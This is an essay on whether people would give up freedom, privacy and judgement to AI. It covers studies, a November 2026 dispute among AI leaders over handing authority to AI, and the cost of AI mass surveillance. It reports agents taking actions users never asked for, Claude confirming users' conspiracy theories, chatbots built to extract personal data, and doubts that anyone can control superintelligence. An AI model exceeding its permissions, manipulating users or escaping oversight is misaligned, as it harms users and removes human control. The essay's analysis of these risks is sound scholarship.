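Later studies mostly agree. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84 per cent of his participants refused the original machine, and that many gave reasons the thought experiment rules out, such as fear that the machine would break down. He also wrote a version about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half outside, so that neither was the status quo. Of those who read it, 55 per cent thought the machine was the better choice for him. But they were also judging for somebody else, so attachment to the status quo can't explain the whole difference.

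In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with two pills. Only 29 per cent of their participants would enter the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent would take one that improved how well they functioned. People seem willing to accept a lot of help as long as they can go on living their own lives. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to have AI's comforts without giving up freedom or privacy.

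Attachment to the status quo therefore explains a good part of the refusal, but not all of it. Even in Weijers' version, 45 per cent preferred reality for a man with no more reason to stay there than to leave. The same attachment would affect how people judge the bargain. People who are used to freedom will tend to refuse a comfortable life without it, but if their grandchildren grow up under a kind ruler, they will tend to want to stay. Neither preference would prove much about which life is better, but if accepting the bargain was a mistake, the grandchildren's attachment could make it very hard to reverse.

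These experiments also test whether people value reality, and someone can live entirely in the real world without being free. In 2014 the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz came closer to testing whether people value freedom. Their participants could make a decision about a risky project themselves or leave it to a partner. Later the participants put a price on the same gambles with no decision attached, which showed what the gambles alone were worth to them. On average they gave up control only when the gamble they got in return was worth about 17 per cent more, so they valued deciding for its own sake. But they did give it up for a large enough gain, and somebody with a superintelligence could easily offer 17 per cent more. The stakes were small, however, and a person might well give up one decision for a modest gain but refuse to give up all of them.

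### The quarrel of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to dispute publicly whether people should ever accept such an offer from AI, an idea people in the field call a "handover". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" about it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he meant that people think a handover is inevitable, which is different from thinking it good. Teslo quotes a laboratory employee who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no alternative after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying.

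Altman attacked the idea of a gradual handover to AI on 18 November at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, where he shared the stage with Greg Brockman. Сизов (2026), in *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме*, reports him as saying that people in Silicon Valley increasingly said this would or should happen, and that it seemed almost absurd to have to fight it. He and Brockman both thought the handover was a terrible idea and disagreed only about how to prevent it, given the pressure on companies and what their competitors might try. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

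A week after the summit, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, linked the idea to Anthropic. Her sources told her that some employees there had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. They argue, for example, that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, once an AI is better at preventing disasters, they consider it irrational or even unethical to refuse to let it do so. Mills also reported that a slide released in litigation described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

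Some of Amodei's own remarks seemed to suggest the same thing. In February he said of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to human scientists. But Mills also reports his view that people will often want "to stay in charge" even where an AI would decide better, which suggests that he doesn't care only about outcomes.

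Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Free will was a poor term for the debate, because a person can have it under a dictator and still have no say in how she is governed. Amodei wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that Amodei compared the matter to old arguments about autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He therefore rejects the case for a kind ruler, for much the same reason as Altman.

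Amodei mainly objected that the report had confused governing with doing a task. He thought handing government to AI was a terrible idea, but he had mixed views about letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole piece of software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that more autonomy for such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases" and would save many lives. He would still accept limits on them. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, mentions two: slowing some uses of AI so people can adjust to losing their jobs, and restricting how independently AI may build the next generation of AI.

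The distinction between completing a task and governing is sound in clear cases, such as a car that takes a woman to her sister's house, but a system that decides who gets parole, a mortgage or a kidney does both. A country that delegated enough of these decisions would hand over most of its government without ever deciding to. Amodei's own 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" suggested, as one possible future economy, that AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people. He added that their judgement could derive from human values, but a system that decides what everyone receives is governing even if its values are good.

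Pettit's notion of freedom is a better test of which decisions to hand over to AI than the type of task. People can safely hand over a decision if they can inspect how the AI makes it, overrule it and take it back. That permits self-driving cars and much of medicine. The test becomes harder to pass as systems improve, because being able to overrule a decision is of little use to people who can't tell whether it was a mistake. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. This could happen without anyone formally handing over power.

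Opinions differ on whether Amodei meant his denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that the denial did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its story. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and cites more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. The remarks Mills collected fit Mowshowitz's reading better, since most are about particular decisions and the one about a whole economy is speculative. Mills's report about the employees may still be accurate. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, although this is one writer's impression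 and not a survey.

Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. That was a fair criticism of most of what they had said up to then, but five days later OpenAI at least proposed something specific, a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Mowshowitz thinks that no company has a workable plan for staying in charge of systems far more capable than itself, and that every alternative to a handover he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, Altman, Amodei and Wang could bring about a handover even if they all sincerely oppose one.

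## Whether people give up privacy and judgement for convenience

Society could hand control to AI without any company or government deciding to, if enough people gradually delegated their own everyday tasks. Altman described something like this to the Federal Reserve in July 2025, when he worried about young people who did whatever ChatGPT told them. Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman's worst-case AI scenario may already be here* places this concern in the last of his three "scary categories", after criminals misusing AI and a rogue AI taking over. In that scenario, society comes to depend on systems it can't understand and moves in a strange direction "even without a drop of malevolence from anyone". Altman said that people were working to prevent the first two, but didn't say the same about the third.

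Experiments can partly answer whether people would gradually trade freedom and privacy for comfort and wealth through their own choices. Economists and psychologists have long studied what people will accept in return for their privacy, but research on how readily people hand their judgement to AI is much newer.

### What people accept for their privacy

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) describes an experiment at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, where 349 women filled in a short survey in exchange for a gift card. The cards were either anonymous and worth $10, or worth $12 but with the shopper's name linkable by the researchers to her purchases. Some women received one card and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two. Swapping took almost no effort because both kinds of card were within arm's reach.

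| How the shopper got her card | Share who ended up with the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card, could swap | 52.1% |
| Chose freely, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose freely, tracked card described first | 26.7% |
| Received the tracked card, could swap | 9.7% |

Women who began with the anonymous card were more than five times as likely to end up with it as women who began with the other card. All four groups chose between the same two cards, so the four figures would have been about the same if the shoppers had put a settled price on their privacy. The order had a smaller effect, which might be due to chance. In a fifth group, the anonymous card was also the more valuable one, and nearly everybody took it, so the shoppers were evidently paying attention.

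Acquisti and colleagues suggest that this could produce a vicious circle, in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less, sell more of it, and then feel they have even less. If that holds for larger stakes, people would accept the bargain more easily the longer they lived with something like it. But $2 and a record of some shopping are small stakes, and someone could be careless about those while guarding her medical records closely.

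People can also protect information in one situation and give it away in another. In an experiment by Svirsky (2025), many participants would give up nearly an hour's wages to keep their Facebook profiles private when the choice was plain. Others chose between a 50-cent bonus and no bonus, knowing that one of the options would mean handing over their profile. They could find out which one instantly and for free by clicking a button. Yet 56 per cent didn't click, many seemingly because they preferred not to know, and only 40 per cent kept their profiles private.

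In autumn 2014, a student club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, studied the 3,108 who signed up. The sign-up form asked students for their friends' email addresses, then asked a random half of them again with the offer of a free pizza. In that half, 5 per cent protected their friends by giving only invalid addresses before the offer, and 2.5 per cent did so after it. Students who had said they cared a lot about privacy responded much like the rest.

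The pizza experiment is weaker evidence of carelessness than its fame suggests. Only one student in twenty had protected friends in this way to begin with. MIT also lists the email addresses in an online directory, so the students really disclosed only who their friends were. The wording of the request also changed with the reward. Students who weren't offered pizza were asked for friends whose Bitcoin addresses they would like to know, while those offered pizza were asked for friends to share it with, which is a much more natural reason to name somebody.

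Other results from the MIT experiment are more worrying. Students chose from four digital wallets that differed in how well they protected privacy. Stanford News (2017) reported that the order in which the wallets were listed seemed to drive many of the choices. The researchers also showed half the students a paragraph about encryption software, expecting it to make them more careful. The software had little to do with the privacy of their Bitcoin, but the students who read about it did less to avoid surveillance, perhaps because it made them feel safe. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) concludes that giving people more information about the trade-offs doesn't stop them from acting against their stated preferences.

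### Indifference, resignation or bad design

People who give away their data for little in return may not care about it, or they may care but think resistance is pointless. They may also have seen a screen that made the private option slow or easy to miss. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that their results could support opposite policies. A government could protect people from small temptations, or it could give less weight to what they say in surveys, where they can say they want privacy without giving anything up.

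Altman seems to think behaviour is the better guide, at least to trust. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether Americans trusted AI companies enough to treat them somewhat like doctors, lawyers and therapists. Altman replied, "By revealed preference, yes," meaning that people's actions show what they prefer.

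People often use services they distrust. In a CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69 per cent of Americans trusted AI developers "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) describes a poll of 1,343 American adults in which about a third had asked a chatbot about health in the past year. Of those, 41 per cent had uploaded personal medical information such as test results, and 65 per cent of those who had done so were worried about its privacy. They evidently wanted an explanation of their test results, and perhaps had no easier way to get one.

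Resignation fits these answers better than indifference does. In a 2015 survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, 58 per cent of Americans wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. If such people are resigned, they should behave differently when they are given real control, and there is some evidence that they do. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and by most estimates a majority of users refused. But refusing took one tap and the apps kept working, so this doesn't show that people would give up a useful service for privacy.

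Bad design has the best experimental support of the three explanations, because people behaved differently when researchers randomly varied their choices. It doesn't rule out the other two. The order of a list could hardly sway a student with strong feelings about surveillance, so some of the MIT students probably cared little about this particular information.

### What people tell chatbots and let agents see

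People hold some things back from chatbots. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey in which 277 chatbot users said how often they shared various kinds of information. Many mentioned their work or education, but they rarely shared passwords, criminal records, religion or political views.

Holding back personal information may not help much, because a model can infer things a user never says. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, generated 240 conversations in which one AI model played a troubled person, with a profile from an American health survey, and another played the chatbot. They instructed the first model to treat personal information as private and to keep sensitive matters vague. They then used a separate model to try to recover 21 facts from each conversation, such as age, occupation and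 severity of depression. It could infer between 33 and 41 per cent of each profile, and its first guess at those facts was right about three-quarters of the time.

A model playing a part may reveal details from its script more readily than a real person would reveal details of her own life. However, the researchers compared the conversations with real counselling transcripts and found a similar amount of disclosure overall. The conversations were about mental health, so it is not very surprising that all but one of the 240 revealed at least one sensitive fact about it.

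What people disclose also depends on how a company builds the chatbot. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) compares three models of different sizes, and the largest drew significantly more personal information from people than the two smaller ones. If that pattern continues, people will disclose more as chatbots improve, without deciding to.

AI agents need wider access than chatbots, and people seem quite willing to grant it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which 95.1 per cent of participants told an agent to "always share" at least once. Many of them reconsidered after the agent made mistakes, which is encouraging but does not prevent the first mistake.

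*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people could protect themselves by setting rules in advance. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second left the checking to a model, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing content, deleting things and reading private information.

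The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, about 20 percentage points less than the people who had to approve each action. The standing-rules group had set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and when the agent asked, they mostly said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133. Some may have liked the extra help, and no real money was at stake. But if people behave the same way with their own accounts, a record of their consent will be poor evidence of what they wanted.

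Programmers do something similar. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Most of the requests are probably for routine commands, so the high approval rate is partly reasonable. Still, the difference suggests that people use their judgement when a question seems worth the effort, but stop using it when they are asked too often.

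### Handing over judgement

When ChatGPT went down for about ten hours in June 2025, TechRadar's John-Anthony Disotto heard from users who hadn't written an email without AI for months and from one who needed it to get to sleep. These accounts show that some people rely heavily on AI, but not how common this is.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure something close to this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly persuade her that the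 land is scrub, press her to put jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. When people delegated decisions, for example, asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, while handing over many decisions in several areas of life counted as severe. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

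Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer still. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

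There were signs of actual harm in a few cases. Some users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and acted on them. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and then regretted it, typically complaining, "It wasn't me."

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. This is perhaps the best evidence for Altman's concern, since it suggests that people may enjoy giving up their judgement and notice the harm only when something goes visibly wrong.

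It could also become a problem in training, because AI companies use people's preferences to decide which answers a model should give. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict the answers people will favour. Using it to select answers didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common, so the company's training method neither strongly encouraged nor reliably discouraged them.

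The study leaves out the kind of reliance that would matter most for the bargain. It examined conversations one at a time, so it could not detect someone who asks one harmless question before every decision she makes. It also could not detect the danger Altman described to Cowen, because each conversation would look normal. In that scenario, everybody talks to the same model and it "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it to. Cowen replied that he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman hoped Cowen was right.

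Experiments differ on how much people defer to AI advice. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School reported in early 2026 that people solving reasoning puzzles did about 25 percentage points better than on their own when their AI assistant was right, and about 15 points worse when the researchers had made it give wrong answers. Many of them therefore followed it whether or not it was right. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who diagnosed written cases with GPT-4 did barely better than doctors without it. GPT-4 alone outscored both groups, so the doctors who had it would have done better to defer more. People probably trust AI most where they are least confident in themselves, which would often be sensible if their confidence were a good guide to their ability.

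### Whether skills survive

Relying on AI is harder to reverse if people lose the ability to do without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in randomised experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, ready to give the correct answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants given the AI earlier solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone. They also skipped more, 20 per cent compared with 11, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

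Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could easily pass that test with AI, so more of them stayed in the AI group. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

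How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who wanted hints may already have been more interested in fractions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same limitation. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked.

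The most discussed evidence from real work concerns colonoscopies. After clinics introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas, experienced doctors working without it found them in 22.4 per cent of procedures, down from 28.4 per cent before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why other researchers dispute that the doctors lost skill. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often adenomas turn up. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, though both would probably have fallen if the doctors had become worse at looking.

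In other experiments, some people who practised with AI later worked as well on their own as people who had practised without it, or better. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that Turkish high-school students who had practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it than students who had never had it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did about as well as the group without AI. In the same year, Benjamin Lira and colleagues found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI wrote better ones on their own a day later than people who had practised alone, apparently because they had learned from good examples.

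These results are reasonably consistent. People keep or improve a skill when the AI gives them something to learn from, and may lose some of it when the AI just supplies answers. Most of the experiments lasted minutes or weeks, so nobody knows how ten years of relying on AI for answers would affect people. Some losses wouldn't matter much. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. The important skill in the trade Altman warns about is telling whether the AI is serving its user well, and none of these studies measured it.

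### What would make the choice free

If people gradually trade freedom and privacy for comfort and wealth, each of them may have agreed to every step, so it matters what counts as a free choice. Doctors and lawyers have long faced this problem with consent. European data protection law requires that people give consent freely, know what they are agreeing to, and can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. These requirements suggest three tests for AI.

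People should understand roughly what they are giving up, and a privacy notice is not enough to ensure that, as the MIT students and Svirsky's participants showed. A stricter test is whether a person would make the same choice with the consequences plainly in front of her. By that standard, Svirsky's participants who didn't click were not making an informed choice, even though they could have seen the information for free.

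People should be able to refuse to give up their privacy without losing something they need. In the KFF poll, 19 per cent of the people who asked AI about health said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason, as did 32 per cent of those on low incomes. Someone who uploads her blood test because she can't afford a doctor is making a sensible decision, but she has little choice about giving up her privacy.

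People who give up privacy or judgement for convenience should be able to change their minds later without being much worse off than if they had never agreed. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo an AI agent's action, as well as whether they had permitted it.

Hardly any important decision passes all three tests perfectly. People marry and emigrate without knowing how it will turn out, and they can't fully undo either, so the tests are a matter of degree. They also don't measure whether a choice is wise. A man who understands what he is giving up, has other options and can change his mind may still prefer to let an AI plan his life, and he would be using his freedom even though others might think his choice sad.

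The full bargain fails the last test almost by definition, because people who have given a ruler unchecked power can't take it back by changing their minds. A majority who want comfort also can't consent on behalf of neighbours who don't. The experiments involved much smaller trades, most of which people could undo, so they don't show that anybody would knowingly accept the full bargain. They do make it more plausible that people could approach it through many small decisions without ever considering it as a whole.

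### An assistant that runs a person's affairs

Suppose a self-employed piano teacher gives an AI assistant access to all her messages and accounts. It arranges lessons, replies to parents, pays her bills and renews her insurance. Altman described something close to this to Cowen in 2025. He wanted to give everyone superintelligence and connect it to "all your services", so that it would learn about them over their lives and do things for them.

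She knows that the assistant reads her messages, since that is why she wanted it. She probably doesn't know what it can infer from them, such as that she is depressed, that she runs short of money every March, or that one pupil's parents are about to separate. The parents never agreed to any of this. She would pass the test of information more easily if the assistant showed her what it had concluded about her and why it had chosen a particular insurer. Asking her to approve every action might protect her better than standing rules, as it did in Yan's simulated day. But Anthropic's figures on programmers suggest that over the months she might start approving nearly everything out of habit. A short weekly list of the decisions that cost money or affected other people might work better, because she might read it.

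In the first month, the teacher can still give up her assistant and do everything herself, as she did the month before. She could lose that option through no fault of her own. If most families get assistants, parents may come to expect an answer within a minute, at any hour, and go to another teacher when they don't get one. Her insurer may close its telephone line because so few customers call. Nobody would have forced her to keep the assistant, and no single family's choice would have made much difference, but she could no longer give it up without losing pupils. Altman's phrase about people "collectively deciding" to live as AI tells them is slightly misleading here, since people would have made their choices separately.

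The arrangement also becomes harder to reverse with time. She can cancel the assistant tomorrow and change her insurance at the next renewal, but she can't take back a tactless message to her sister, and how much of her data the company deletes after she cancels depends on its policies and the law. After five years she may have forgotten when her taxes are due and which bills she pays, though she could relearn that in a few weeks. Losing the ability to tell good decisions from bad ones would be more serious, because she would then see no reason to cancel even if the assistant were serving her badly. If the gift-card experiment is any guide, she may also value her lost privacy less by then.

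The same arrangement could therefore be a free choice in its first month and a much less free one in its fifth year, without her making any further decision. One simple remedy would be for the assistant to ask her once a year whether to continue, and to stop unless she says yes. She could also keep one or two jobs for herself, such as writing to her family. But neither would bring back the insurer's telephone line. A law requiring insurers, banks and doctors to go on dealing with people who have no assistant would protect her ability to manage without one better than any setting in the product.

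## What AI does to surveillance and what limits it

The piano teacher's assistant reads her messages because she asked it to, but a government could use the same kind of model to read people's messages without their consent. Altman fears that AI will make governments want more surveillance. AI also makes surveillance much cheaper.

For decades, governments have been able to collect more communications than they could read. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, handled 600 million "telephone events" a day in 2012. About 550 British and American analysts were sifting through what it intercepted, or more than a million events a day for each analyst. Agencies coped by filtering for particular phone numbers or words. Such a filter can't tell a bomb threat from a film review that uses the same words, and it misses anyone who uses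 a nickname. People whose messages were stored could therefore be fairly confident that nobody would ever read them, mainly because agencies had too few staff.

Language models remove most of that shortage. An official can, for example, ask a model in ordinary language to list everyone who seems likely to join Saturday's march, and the model checks every message, in dozens of languages. Speech-recognition software can turn telephone calls into text, and models that accept images can describe photographs or transcribe handwritten letters. Another model can then sort all this text by person. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes this last step as assembling "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". The official can also search the whole archive next year with a new question, including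 messages that seemed harmless when people sent them.

### The price of reading everyone

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the token. The cost of having a model read everything a population says is therefore easy to estimate:

Yearly cost = people × words a day × tokens per word × price per token × 365

Processing 16,000 words a day for each of 330 million people would cost about $256 million a year, assuming 1.33 tokens per word and a price of $0.10 per million tokens.

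Some of these inputs need updating. The Census Bureau estimated the American population at about 342 million in July 2025. The figure of 16,000 words comes from a 2007 study of recordings by Matthias Mehl and colleagues, but when Mehl and others repeated the work in 2025 with 2,197 people, the average was nearer 13,000. OpenAI's rule of thumb is still about 1.33 tokens per English word. Its cheapest model in August 2025, GPT-5 nano, cost $0.05 per million input tokens. These figures bring the total down to about $108 million, which is probably already too high because prices have been falling fast.

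However, the formula starts from written words, and most of what people say is never written down. If they speak at about 150 words a minute, each person produces some 87 minutes of speech a day, and software has to transcribe it before a language model can read it. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, is available from several companies at very different prices, including Groq, which rents out fast AI chips. At 2025 list prices, a year of everything Americans say would cost roughly this much:

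| Task | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts with GPT-5 nano | $108 million |
| Reading transcripts with GPT-5, a much stronger model | $2.7 billion |
| Transcribing speech with Whisper on Groq's chips | $7 billion |
| Transcribing speech with Whisper through OpenAI | $65 billion |

Congress gave the National Intelligence Program $76.5 billion in 2024, so the United States could easily afford the reading, but transcription at OpenAI's price would take most of the budget. A government with its own computers would pay less than that price because Whisper's weights are public. Emails and text messages are by far the cheapest to monitor because they need no transcription.

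The sum also leaves out collection, and no government has a microphone near every conversation. It doesn't include storage, the model's written answers, its mistakes, or the salaries of the people who follow up on what it finds.

### False alarms

Checking false alarms could easily cost more than having AI read the conversations. If the system reviewed each American's day and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would produce 342,000 false alarms a day, even though that error rate would be good for software judging people's intentions from their conversations. If there were 10,000 real plotters and the system caught nine in ten of them, only about one alarm in 39 would be genuine. Spending an hour on each alarm would take around 60,000 analysts, allowing for weekends.

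The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 of the country's 16.4 million people. It also had roughly 189,000 informants. At the same ratio of staff to population, the United States would need 1.9 million full-time staff. Even with a crude filter, the AI system would need only about 3 per cent of that number, and it would cover everyone. By a common estimate, the Stasi opened 90,000 letters a day in the 1980s. If each was 300 words long, GPT-5 nano could read a day's letters for about $1.80, not including the cost of opening and scanning them.

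The comparison is inexact because Stasi officers also spied abroad and guarded politicians, and an informant could provoke a conversation in someone's kitchen, while a model can only read what reaches it. False alarms matter less to a secret police force than to detectives looking for a bomber. Critics of a government are far more common than bombers, so a larger share of the alarms would be correct. A ruler who only wants to frighten people can also do so while targeting some of the wrong ones, and one who wants to know which towns are restless doesn't need to be right about any individual.

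### Effects on protest and reading

Cheap surveillance matters more to freedom if it changes what people do. "AI-tocracy", a 2023 paper by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, looked for such a change in China. It compared 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with nearly three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the three months after unrest in their area.

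It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because governments probably buy most where they expect trouble. To get around this, the four economists looked at fine days, when people protest more. They found that fine weather brought out fewer protests in places that had already bought more facial recognition. They also found that companies with these contracts later developed more new software, including for commercial customers. A government's demand for control can thus help grow an AI industry that then supplies it with better tools.

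The study may overstate how well the technology worked, because censors keep some protests out of the news and places with better surveillance may also have better censorship. A contract shows that police bought a system but not how they used it. Facial recognition deters people from going to a square, so the findings may not apply to systems that read what people say at home.

In his 2016 study "Chilling Effects", Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, over 32 months from January 2012. After Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, visits fell by about 20 per cent, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar fall. Some readers seem to have avoided the terrorism-related articles even though reading them was legal.

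The size of the fall is less certain. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to these articles just before the disclosures, so some of the decline may have been a return to normal. Monthly totals also can't show who stopped reading or why. But Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller decline in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble, which makes it more likely that the effect was real.

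### What governments have done since 2025

Some of the clearest evidence that officials want language models for surveillance comes from OpenAI. In February 2025 the company banned ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, whose users wanted help with a tool to monitor Western social media for protests against China. In October it banned others, including one whose user wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to flag trips by Uyghurs. The request doesn't show that the system was ever built, so these cases are better evidence of intentions than of results. OpenAI found the accounts only because it can examine its users' chats, which is also a form of surveillance.

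The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in December 2025 that Chinese state-backed researchers were developing models to monitor public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. If these models work well, they will matter more than another Chinese-language model, because few officials can read these languages, which has given their speakers more privacy.

Democracies use AI surveillance too. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas whose visas it could cancel. American immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs of their faces. Illinois and Chicago, which sued over the app in January 2026, said agents had used it more than 100,000 times.

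London's police have published better figures on accuracy. In the year to September 2025, their live facial-recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces, led to 962 arrests and produced ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. But a system this accurate also makes it practical to check everyone who walks down a street. According to eWeek, Altman agreed in his interview with Theo Von that widespread facial recognition was probably inevitable and would make cities safer, but he found the loss of privacy "dystopic".

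### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act contains some of the most specific bans. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited:

- building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras
- using people's faces or bodies to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits
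- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated harm
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

The exceptions allow police, for example, to search for a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, or to prevent an imminent attack. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

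Hungary tested these rules almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, which were to include the Budapest Pride march. More than 100,000 people marched anyway in June, and police later said they would not fine them. The threat of surveillance evidently doesn't always deter people, at least when there are too many of them to punish easily.

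The Act has two large gaps. It doesn't apply to military or national security uses, where mass surveillance usually begins. And most of its bans concern faces, bodies and profiles, so it does little to stop police from using a language model to read a million messages they already hold. Other European law restricts how police may get those messages. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly ruled against keeping everybody's communications data, though it allows more when a country faces a serious threat to national security.

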